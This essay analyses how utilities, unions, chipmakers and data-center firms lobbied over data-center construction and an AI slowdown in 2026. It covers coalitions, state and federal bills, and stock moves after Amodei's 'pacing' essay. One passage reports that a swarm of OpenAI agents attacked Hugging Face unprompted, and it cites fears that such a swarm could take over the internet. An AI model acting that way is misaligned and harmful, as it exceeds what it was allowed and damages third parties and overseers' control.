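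Anthropic listed the AI Overwatch Act (on chip exports), the Ratepayer Protection Act and rules on children's safety. Nvidia listed export controls, competition policy, 6G networks and quantum computing. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly cautions that listing a subject shows neither support nor opposition. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told Infobae that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. The reports can't support a claim that strong, though the companies do want to influence the rules. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), summarizing the Financial Times, says that AI companies were trying to halt tougher regulation and shape rules on data centers and on testing advanced models.

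None of the four lobbying reports described earlier mentions a limit on training. Three list AI in terms general enough to cover almost anything, but the bills they name are mostly about electricity. Among widely lobbied bills, the national moratorium from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez probably comes closest to a frontier slowdown. It would stop data-center construction until the government puts AI safeguards in place, and Cama says it received significant attention in the filings. A utility or union has an obvious reason to oppose that bill whatever it thinks of the safeguards.

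The records don't mention a cap on frontier training because lobbyists report on bills and rules that they expect officials to consider, and Congress has not come close to voting on such a cap. The records are therefore good evidence that suppliers fight over power bills and building permits, but weak evidence that they would stay out of a fight over training.

### The Data Center Coalition and the AI Infrastructure Coalition

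Lobbying reports also can't show whether organizations are working together. For that, the best evidence is the groups they have formally joined.

Federal lobbying spending by the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade association, rose 284% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Shimel. Its lobbying report covered the Ratepayer Protection Act, permits, grid connections, taxes, supply chains and workers. The coalition says its members will pay the full cost of the energy they use, but it objects to rules that apply only to data centers.

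The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which launched in November 2025, is much closer to what people have in mind when they describe a coalition of AI suppliers. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* lists 15 members:

- Five power companies: Duke Energy, Entergy, NextEra, PG&E and Pinnacle West
- Two data-center landlords: Digital Realty and QTS
- Three hyperscalers: Google, Meta and Microsoft
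- Three makers or operators of network equipment: Cisco, Corning and Lumen
- ExxonMobil and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz

Beyond construction permits, the group promised to promote President Trump's AI Action Plan and resist growing scrutiny of the industry. Its chairs, former Arizona senator Kyrsten Sinema and former Republican congressman Garret Graves of Louisiana, described the country's choice as winning the AI race with China or letting China export the technology of the future. A group that argues this way would probably oppose a frontier slowdown, at least one that didn't include China.

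How far the utilities would go along is less clear. Duke and Google can both support faster permits and still disagree about who should pay for a power line, which the group's announced demands don't mention. A utility may also join a trade group mainly to stay close to its largest future customers. The membership list proves that these companies have agreed to cooperate on something, which companies with aligned interests don't always do. It doesn't show how much money each contributes or which fights they would join.

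The group said it would speak for semiconductor manufacturers, but Axios does not name Nvidia, AMD or Intel among the group's members. It also does not name OpenAI, Anthropic or any labor union.

### The American Infrastructure Alliance

The building trades were already working with OpenAI when their national union federation, NABTU, announced a formal partnership with the company in March 2026. The partnership covered training for construction workers, "policy development" and "project entitlement" (getting the approvals a project needs). Associated Press' *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) reports that the unions have become allies of the technology companies in fights with local residents and hostile legislators. The unions often repeat the argument that the United States is in a race with China.

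The American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) launched on September 28 and calls itself the first nationwide coalition of labor and business of its kind. Its backers include OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, Blackstone and QTS. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) lists the unions as the IBEW and those representing plumbers and pipefitters, ironworkers, sheet metal workers, and insulators. Indiana Public Media reports 20 member organizations, including Digital Realty.

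The four main business backers are less diverse than they look, because Blackstone owns QTS and SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors. The unions therefore add more to the alliance than a fifth company would. They have members in almost every state who can speak at public meetings about their own jobs, and many Democrats find it hard to vote against them. The companies probably supply most of the money, though Nichols describes the budget only as multimillion-dollar.

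The alliance's members would accept rules that require large energy users to pay their own electricity costs, developments to meet clear environmental standards, and companies to make enforceable commitments on costs, water and community benefits. In return, the alliance hopes state and local officials will not impose moratoriums. It plans to start in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

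Part of this offer adds little to OpenAI's costs, because the company had already signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Its signers promise to pay for the power plants and lines that serve their data centers, even if they don't use them. The pledge is voluntary, so a state would still gain something by writing the promise into law.

Indiana Public Media credits the alliance with influence in Kokomo, where the mayor's conditions for data centers include those the alliance proposed. But he published them in August, and the alliance didn't begin working with officials until September. Alliance members such as Digital Realty and the IBEW may have influenced him separately, or he may have reached similar conclusions on his own, as a mayor who wanted both tax revenue and the IBEW's support easily could.

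Digital Realty and QTS belong to both the AI Infrastructure Coalition and the American Infrastructure Alliance. These landlords connect utilities and hyperscalers in one group with unions and OpenAI in the other. A moratorium could raise rents on their existing buildings, so their membership suggests they care more about the sites they hope to develop, or about what their tenants want.

### The alliance's polls

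The alliance paid for the August 2026 survey in Indiana, in which just over two-thirds of residents had a negative view of data centers and 17% had a positive one. Support for building more rose from 19% to 44% after respondents learned about the alliance's proposed guardrails.

Graham Newhall, a spokesperson for the alliance, said this gave politicians a way to win support for data centers without a moratorium. The result is encouraging for the industry, but there are reasons to discount it. The alliance paid for the poll and wanted a particular answer. Respondents heard about the guardrails from a pollster, with no opponent there to ask who would enforce them, and had to imagine that the rules would work. At least 24 Indiana counties had passed moratoriums by August, and people who attend rezoning hearings are usually more opposed than the average state resident.

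The alliance reports a bigger shift in Ohio, where 67% of respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. Nichols reports that opinion reversed once respondents considered data centers that promised cheap power, new jobs and more tax revenue. Promised results like these are easier to like than rules. A respondent could sensibly support a data center that lowered everyone's bills and still doubt that the one proposed nearby would do so.

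As reported, both polls are about data centers, not the pace of AI development. An Indiana resident who wants a data center to pay for its own power might also want AI labs to train models more slowly, or might never have thought about it.

### Lobbying in the states

Federal reports omit most lobbying by utilities and unions because states make the decisions that matter most to these groups. Each state has its own disclosure law, so there is no national total for state lobbying on data centers. A federal report can include state lobbying if the company uses the tax-code method, but it doesn't list the state amount separately.

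Utilities also seek approvals through formal state proceedings that hardly resemble lobbying. A company that wants a new power plant or a large-load tariff makes its case before the state commission with lawyers and expert witnesses. These proceedings produce thousands of pages of public testimony, but federal lobbying totals don't include the money spent on them. Southern's $3.2 million therefore probably leaves out much of the work that matters most to Georgia Power's profits.

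The unions have been particularly visible in state capitals. The IBEW's message to members against moratoriums applied to bills nationwide, and Plautz describes unions pushing back against Democrats who are normally their allies. Their arguments can differ considerably from a technology company's. Rob Bair, who heads Pennsylvania's building trades council, told the Associated Press that communities should decide what they need, such as changes to the project or millions of dollars for schools, and ask for it. A local official may find this easier to accept than an argument about China, particularly from someone who lives nearby.

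The American Infrastructure Alliance has added advertising to this effort. Its Texas ads appeal to Governor Greg Abbott, who paused data-center approvals in August, and argue that the state can protect its residents and keep building. Nichols reports that the alliance is preparing for the 2027 state legislative sessions and the 2028 presidential campaign rather than advertising heavily before the 2026 midterms. Another group took on the midterm advertising, and at the end of August Curi (2026) reported on its campaign in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*.

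### Who pays for the super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Tech Oversight, citing the campaign-finance group Issue One, says technology companies put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterms. That is more than Bloomberg Government's estimate for all AI-related lobbying in 2025.

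Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, had raised over $100 million by November 2025. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An affiliated organization, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal AI law that would override state laws. Meta launched two super PACs, one of which pledged "tens of millions" to state candidates.

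No utility, landlord, chipmaker or construction union appears among these named donors. The list is incomplete and a year old, and super PACs also report smaller donors to the Federal Election Commission, so a supplier may have given money. But the large early donations came from AI companies, their executives and their investors. The suppliers' strongest link to the super PACs is indirect, through the AI Infrastructure Coalition. Its members include Duke, Entergy and the other utilities, as well as Andreessen Horowitz and Meta, which both fund super PACs.

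The first announced target of the super PAC Leading the Future was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. According to Lau and colleagues, the bill would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and report major incidents, and would have prohibited them from releasing "high-risk" models. Such a ban could directly delay a frontier model, unlike a rule about electricity costs. So far, the AI industry and its investors seem to be paying for the electoral fight over frontier AI, while utilities and unions focus on construction and power.

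Suppliers may have stayed out because they don't care much about laws like the RAISE Act, which would have cost an electrician or a transformer factory very little. Or they may be free riding. If Leading the Future is already spending $100 million to defeat candidates who want to restrict AI, Duke Energy gets whatever benefit there is without paying for it or angering the state officials who set its rates. Unions have another reason for caution, since many of the Democrats whom the AI industry opposes vote with labor on wages and organizing. The donor lists don't show which of these explanations is right. A supplier's reaction to an actual proposal to slow frontier AI would be much better evidence.

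## Who won the fights over data-center construction

Congress has never voted on a limit on frontier training, but in 2026 it took up several bills on data centers, as did many state legislatures. Governors and local voters also made decisions about data centers. The outcomes are the best test so far of whether suppliers' lobbying works, although most bills in Congress fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them.

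### The national moratorium bill

Sanders introduced his moratorium bill in the Senate in March, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a law firm's survey of new rules. The bill would halt work on data centers that need 20 megawatts or more until "strong national safeguards" are in place. Troutman Pepper Locke lists some of what those safeguards would have to ensure:

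- Data centers don't raise consumers' electricity costs or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can approve or reject projects.
- Developers use union labor and pay prevailing wages.
- AI data centers receive no government subsidies.

None of these conditions concerns the safety of AI models, but the firm's list is partial. If these were the only conditions, the halt could end while labs trained more dangerous models than before, or last for years because electricity bills kept rising. Sanders has given broader reasons for slowing down. He wants time to understand what AI will do to the economy, privacy and children's mental health, and he also mentioned "existential threats", according to Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*.

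The electricians' and plumbers' unions both campaigned against a national halt, but the halt would probably have failed without their opposition. Republicans controlled both chambers, and most opposed a halt. Democrats were divided. Pallone endorsed one, while Josh Gottheimer, another New Jersey Democrat, said it would "hand AI over to China". Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so a vote then would be a much better test of the unions' influence.

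### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The Ratepayer Protection Act would require state regulators to consider a new standard for data centers, but not to adopt it. They would have a year to start considering it and two years to decide, according to POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*. Under the standard, a data center of 100 megawatts or more would pay the full added cost of the power plants and lines built to serve it, even if it later canceled its contract.

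The committee voted 52 to 0 for the version limited to data centers, which steelmakers backed and the Data Center Coalition opposed (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). The coalition's objection was reasonable, because a steel mill that needs a new power line can raise its neighbors' bills too. *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026), a statement from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, also argued that the rule should cover both steel mills and data centers.

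On September 16, the House passed the narrower bill 417 to 3. Commentator Nick Sortor reported that the three opponents were Democrats, according to Hindustan Times' *US House passes Ratepayer Protection Act*.

The vote was a clear defeat for the Data Center Coalition, but House members gave up very little by passing the bill. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports that both lead sponsors and many Republican cosponsors were in competitive races. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making.

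The bill then failed in the Senate. KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs* reports that senators voted 57 to 43 to advance it on September 30, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Only four Democrats voted yes. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "totally optional". Democrats preferred the GRID Savings Act, which would require large data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they need.

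Democrats also had an electoral reason to block the bill. Its Senate sponsor, Ohio Republican Jon Husted, was trailing in his re-election race, and his opponent had been attacking his past support for data centers. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, agreed that the bill didn't accomplish much but said it "probably would help" Husted, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted’s Campaign*.

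A bill that the Data Center Coalition opposed died because of senators who wanted data centers to pay more. Anyone who looked only at the outcome would count this as a win for the industry.

### Trump's voluntary pledge

The industry had already accepted a weaker version of the same idea. Technology companies signed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, and the White House expanded it in July to 187 utilities, cooperatives and developers, along with 23 governors. The White House said the signers covered about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, according to POWER. That figure measures the size of the participating utilities and doesn't show how much data centers will pay.

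Most Republicans preferred the pledge to a construction pause, Long and Webb report, so it gave them something to offer angry voters. But the pledge didn't delay binding rules for long. Florida, Tennessee and Oklahoma adopted laws on data-center costs in May, McGuireWoods reports. Congress approved a national law in December.

### Faster permits in return for higher charges

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) passed the Senate 62 to 33 in November and the House 249 to 176 on December 1. Trump had signaled he would sign it. The act sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and gives opponents 150 days to file many kinds of lawsuits against federal approvals, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). These limits apply to pipelines, mines and power lines as well as data centers.

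The act also makes data centers pay more toward the grid. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which describes the bill before the Senate vote, reports that federal regulators would have 270 days to revise their policy on transmission prices, and that data centers of 20 megawatts or more would be subject to further protections for other customers. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who cosponsored the bill, estimates that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years. That is roughly $35 billion more than under current policy, according to Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026).

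An extra $3.5 billion a year is about 0.5% of what the four largest hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026. A developer might pay its share to get a power line a year sooner. But under the act, a data center still needs state and local permits, and faster federal reviews won't help a developer whose county has a moratorium.

Suppliers were clearly on the winning side. According to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026), clean-energy companies, fossil-fuel companies, infrastructure developers and labor organizations supported the bill, while many environmental groups opposed it. The bill also needed Democratic votes. Without the 46 it received from House Democrats, it would have had 203, ten short of a majority of those voting. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat and another cosponsor, promised more than 100,000 jobs, most of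 them union.

The technology companies' position is less clear. Mother Jones reports that major AI companies avoided public statements, but KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026) lists many big technology companies among the bill's supporters. Both may be right if large cloud companies supported it while AI labs kept quiet. The Data Center Coalition hadn't endorsed the bill as of early November, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*.

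The bill passed partly for reasons other than data centers. Energy companies had wanted faster permits for years, and Republicans were about to lose control of Congress. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists told KIOS that supporters of fossil fuels and of clean energy each expected their own projects to benefit. Suppliers can claim part of this victory, but most of them would probably have fought for the bill without an AI boom.

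### Statewide halts in New York and Texas

In June, the New York legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The bill also required prevailing wages on data centers above 5 megawatts and a separate electricity rate for those above 20, according to *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by July 14, when she issued an executive order that pauses permits for up to a year, but only for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Her order would still allow permits for a 30-megawatt data center, which the bill would block.

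New York's data center moratorium bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul in early December, and many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). The bill fails if she vetoes it, or if it reaches her after the legislature has adjourned and she leaves it unsigned for 30 days. Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026) explains that the bill exempts projects already under construction when it takes effect.

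The IBEW's opposition didn't prevent a halt, and no public evidence shows that union pressure led Hochul to choose the higher threshold. She is a moderate who faced an election in November, so she may have wanted a compromise anyway. The industry also had fewer local defenders in New York than in Virginia. New York has 132 data centers, about half as many as Virginia's Loudoun County.

Hochul wasn't trying to slow AI in general. Her office's statement on the halt, reposted by EIN Presswire as *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, also promotes Empire AI, a state program she launched to support AI research.

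On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centers while the grid operator and the utility commission carried out an audit. The parent company of Oncor, the state's largest transmission utility, supported him. A pause should have been much harder to impose in Texas, because developers have planned more data-center capacity there than in any other state.

The audit was meant to remove speculative requests, which could help serious developers get connected sooner, so some suppliers might gain from the halt if it's short. The halt applies to grid connections, not to construction itself, so a developer with its own power plant may be able to continue. Abbott also had political reasons. He was running for re-election, and he lost in November to a Democrat who had also promised a pause.

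### A veto in Maine and a stalemate in Illinois

Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it and lawmakers failed to override her. She objected to its effect on a $550 million project on a former industrial site in Jay, McGuireWoods reports. A single project with a clear local benefit seems to have mattered more than any national alliance. But Mills also went against the industry by signing a law that bars data centers from state business tax incentives.

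Long and Webb report that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by mid-July, but only the legislatures in Maine and New York had passed one, and neither governor had signed it. Other counts from May to July range from 11 to 14 states, perhaps because some leave out bills that had already failed. Plautz found that unions helped defeat data-center bills in several states. But moratorium bills often fail even without organized opposition, especially when sponsors introduce them mainly to attract attention.

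The industry and unions have had a more direct influence in Illinois, where both are negotiating over the text of the POWER Act. The bill would regulate data centers' energy and water use and require them to tell host communities more about their plans. It failed in the spring session, and talks broke down again during the fall veto session, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026). Environmental groups blamed proposals from organized labor and the Data Center Coalition. House sponsor Robyn Gabel told reporters that "everything" remained to be settled. The parties still disagreed about diesel generators, payments to communities, and whether data centers must adjust their power use to suit the grid.

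The bill's Senate sponsor, Ram Villivalam, then filed a 48-page alternative to the 638-page act. It would require developers to make annual payments to host communities, but it left out some of the most contested rules on energy and water. The Data Center Coalition said its members already made such payments. Governor JB Pritzker's office said the alternative didn't match his principles. Environmental groups called for a full moratorium until lawmakers agreed on comprehensive rules, and a Democratic representative introduced a bill to impose one. Negotiators hoped to have new text by December 18.

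The industry benefits from the delay because developers can keep building under the existing rules. Illinois is therefore probably the best example of unions and data-center companies holding up a binding law together. But the act also covers so many subjects that agreement is difficult, and the stalemate has pushed some of its supporters toward a complete halt.

### Counting local moratoriums and blocked projects

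Local governments have restricted data centers much more often than states have. The most common estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | Period | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 100 localities | About a year to spring 2026 | Construction moratoriums |
| More than 100 local governments | 2026 | Bans or other restrictions |
| $64 billion | Up to early 2025 | Projects blocked or delayed |
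| $156 billion | 2025 | 48 projects blocked or delayed |

Troutman Pepper Locke gives the first and last estimates, and McGuireWoods gives the other two. The two counts of local governments overlap, so adding them would count some governments twice. The second count is broader because it includes governments that restricted construction without banning it, such as Longmont, Colorado, which limited data centers' energy use to 5% of regional grid capacity.

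Data Center Watch published its $64 billion estimate in 2025, so McGuireWoods is wrong to present it as a result of restrictions adopted in 2026. The $156 billion covers more recent opposition but only includes projects whose cost is public. Both totals count a delayed project at its full value, even if the developer starts building six months later, so they show how much investment ran into opposition rather than how much the country lost.

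The number of moratoriums can also mislead, because a county where no developer wanted to build counts the same as Denver. Still, suppliers have failed to stop local restrictions from spreading. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Long and Webb that the industry's real worry about New York was the precedent.

### What voters decided in 2026

A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their communities, McGuireWoods reports. People often oppose large buildings near their homes that they would accept elsewhere, so the poll doesn't measure support for a national halt. But local opinion matters a great deal when county boards decide what gets built.

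In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves a say over local tax financing for future large projects. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved the first permanent data-center ban in the United States to pass by popular vote. In November, local measures to restrict or ban data centers passed by wide margins almost everywhere they were on the ballot, according to The Nation's *Voters Just Rejected Data Centers and Big Tech*, an opinion piece that opposes BAAJA. Places that put data centers on the ballot probably had unusually strong opposition, so these results may not represent the whole country.

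Democrats also won both houses of Congress. The Standard credits anger over data centers and electricity costs with helping them, while The Nation attributes their victory to outrage over corruption and inequality. Because voters can be angry about several things, the congressional results are much weaker evidence of how they feel about data centers than a local referendum is.

### The market fall of November 5

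Two days after the election, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since the tariff announcement of April 2025. Suppliers fell further, with Nvidia losing 9.3%, AMD 17.3% and GE Vernova 7.5%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost 2% to 4%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost about $2.3 trillion in value.

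The Standard attributes the fall to fears of closer scrutiny of AI. The larger losses among suppliers fit that explanation, since a construction limit would cut orders for chips and turbines while leaving the hyperscalers with their existing businesses. The timing fits less well, because the Dow Jones index rose 3% on November 4, when investors already knew most of the results. That was its best day after a midterm election since 1982. Investors may have taken a day to think about what Democrats would do, or other news may have contributed.

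If Leicht is right that politicians won't pass policies that crash the stock market, we would expect them to retreat from limits on data centers. The Senate did approve BAAJA two weeks later, even though the investment firm TD Cowen had cut its estimate of the bill's chances from 40% to 25% after the election. But the bill was years in the making, and its sponsors had introduced it in September. Politicians could take the fall in share prices as a warning about what limits might do, but it's too early to know whether they will.

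### The opponents and their best argument

The opposition includes residents worried about noise and water, households with rising electricity bills, many environmental groups, and politicians from both parties. Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman from South Carolina, supports a pause in her state. In North Carolina's Senate race, Democrat Roy Cooper said that data centers should pay their own energy costs and that communities should have the final say, and Republican Michael Whatley said much the same, Hindustan Times reports.

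Most of these people are not campaigning for a frontier slowdown, but some worry about AI itself as well as data centers. Pallone told the House that Americans were furious about what unchecked development could mean for their communities, jobs "or even for their lives", according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*.

The best argument for a moratorium is that mistakes are harder to fix after construction. A state that pauses for a year and finds that its existing rules were good enough has lost a year, but if it builds first under inadequate rules, residents can be stuck with the costs for decades. This is because power plants last much longer than data centers' contracts. The people who live nearby also have the most influence before construction starts, since the county depends on the data center's taxes once it is running and has little reason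 to close it.

This is a good argument for a short pause with a clear purpose, such as New York's environmental study, but a weaker one when a state has no plan for agreeing on the rules. Illinois legislators have negotiated through two sessions without a result, so a moratorium there that waits for a comprehensive law could last for years. A state can also apply new cost rules to future contracts without stopping construction.

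### The industry's reply

The industry and the unions say a moratorium sends jobs and investment elsewhere. This is a serious problem for one state acting alone. In Illinois, both warned that projects would go to states with weaker protections for ratepayers and the environment, which would be bad for environmental groups too. But the argument doesn't show that the country would lose many jobs, because another state would gain most of them.

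Supporters of data-center construction also say that delays would help China. Trump wrote that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want", according to The Standard. This argument is strongest against a national halt, because developers can't move to another state. It is much weaker against a county ban, because a 100-megawatt campus that moves from Kentucky to Ohio still adds to American computing power.

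It is hard to argue both that a local moratorium helps China and that blocked projects will be built elsewhere. If the projects move to the next state, China gains very little, and if they don't, the threat to build elsewhere is mostly empty. Neither argument does much to address the concerns of residents who only want the data center to pay for its own power line.

### What suppliers prevented, softened and lost

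Suppliers probably helped defeat moratorium bills in state legislatures, where unions have been most active, and contributed to the delay in Illinois. They had much less to do with the absence of a national halt, which never had enough votes in 2026 to be a serious threat. In Maine, the project in Jay mattered more than suppliers did.

The suppliers have had more success in shaping rules that still let them build. Shapiro wrote his Pennsylvania standards with union leaders, and his August order allows large data centers to go ahead if their developers pay for all the grid upgrades the projects need. But the state won't issue permits until local governments have approved a project, and McGuireWoods warns that this could make the order act as a moratorium in many places. BAAJA is better for the suppliers because it speeds up federal permits and mainly costs data centers money.

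Suppliers lost in New York, in more than 100 localities and on most of the November ballots. Developers also lost in Texas, though the state's largest transmission utility supported the halt. The worst defeats came where a governor or local voters could act directly. Lobbyists can try to stop a bill in committee, in either chamber and at the governor's desk. They have fewer chances to stop an executive order, and most of the voters who decide a referendum dislike the idea of a data center nearby.

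## How suppliers responded when AI labs asked to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of several AI labs asked for something much closer to a frontier slowdown than that year's construction bills and moratoriums, which targeted buildings. The suppliers' response over the following weeks is the most direct evidence so far of how they would react to a slowdown. That evidence is limited because the labs proposed no bill and President Trump rejected the idea within two days.

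### What the labs proposed

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his essay on Saturday, September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

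1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

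Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. None of his steps explicitly limits data-center construction or chip purchases, but the second could mean anything from shared safety tests to a cap on computing power. Suppliers therefore could not reliably estimate how much business they might lose.

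Nvidia had a separate reason to dislike the essay. Amodei also backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions would reduce Nvidia's sales even if American labs bought as many chips as before.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said his company would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that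 Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That is closer to pausing deployment than to slowing training.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. It still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praised the labs for letting evaluators in, the easiest step, but found that after two months they still weren't providing all the access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

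### Share prices on September 14

When stock markets opened on the Monday after the essay, shares in companies that sell to data centers fell, while shares in most of the hyperscalers that buy from them rose.

| Company or index | Change on September 14 | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials | −7.1% to −9.7% | At the close |
| GE Vernova | −8.6% | At the close |
| Constellation Energy | −5.4% | About 10 a.m. |
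| Nvidia | −3.4% | At the close |
| Amazon | −1.6% | Morning |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | At the close |
| Meta | +1.4% | Morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | Morning |

The hyperscalers' figures come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026), and Constellation's from ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026). finanzen.at's *Why Did GE Vernova Stock Fall Today?* (2026) gives GE Vernova's closing figure, and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) gives the others. Alphabet and Meta probably closed higher than their figures in the table, because the communication services sector, which includes both, closed up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

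Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg why a slowdown might affect hyperscalers and their suppliers in opposite ways. If AI keeps improving quickly, hyperscalers have to keep building to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and "just digest what they have". Customers would keep paying for the existing data centers while construction spending fell. He compared this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse construction after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged. If he is right, a frontier slowdown would save hyperscalers some of the money that their suppliers would lose, so hyperscalers, the richest companies in the chain, might not help suppliers fight it.

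These reports don't include closing prices for any regulated utility or data-center landlord, but Xinhua's sector figures give a rough limit on the losses. Technology and industrials did worst, falling 1.67% and 1.44%, so utilities and real estate must each have lost less than 1.44% or gained. The utilities sector also includes independent generators such as Constellation, which suggests that regulated utilities held up well. The limit is much less informative for data-center landlords. If they made up a tenth of the real estate sector, a 10% fall in their shares would have lowered it by only one percentage point.

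### What else could explain the fall

Investors had other bad news that Monday. Oil neared $110 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time since 2023, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026). Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates two days later. Higher rates reduce the present value of profits a company expects years from now. They especially hurt utilities, which borrow heavily.

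Rates and oil don't explain the split very well. Higher rates should have hurt Alphabet as well as Nvidia. When oil prices eased later in the day, the Nasdaq-100 recovered part of its early loss, but GE Vernova's loss grew from 7.4% in early trading to 8.6%. Software companies such as Intuit and Adobe, which had fallen that year because investors feared AI competitors, rose 5.6% and 3% in the morning, as we would expect if investors thought AI might improve more slowly.

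The effect of OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is harder to separate from the essay's effect. Altman announced the decision in an interview published that Saturday, citing safety concerns. An offering would have raised money for chips and data centers, so suppliers' shares might have fallen on the news even if investors expected training to continue at full speed. Shares of SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell about 11% in Tokyo.

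Price changes also depend on both how likely investors think an event is and how much damage they think it would do. GE Vernova's 8.6% fall could reflect a 20% chance of losing 43% of its value or an 86% chance of losing 10%. Several analysts thought a slowdown was unlikely. Timothy Arcuri of UBS called the debate a significant new risk for chip companies but didn't expect a fundamental slowdown, dpa-AFX reports. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis said there wouldn't be a "material slowdown", according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. If most investors agreed, even these modest losses imply that they thought a real slowdown would hurt suppliers badly.

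But suppliers' shares often move this much. GE Vernova fell 6% on the morning of November 10, when traders reversed the previous day's rally (Moadel, 2026, *GE Vernova Declines 6% as AI Power Stocks Give Back Monday's Rally*). Vertiv had lost nearly 10% in a single session before Amodei's essay (Sirois, 2026, *Vertiv Has Cooled For 3 Months*). The fact that suppliers' and customers' shares moved in opposite directions is therefore better evidence of exposure than the size of any one fall.

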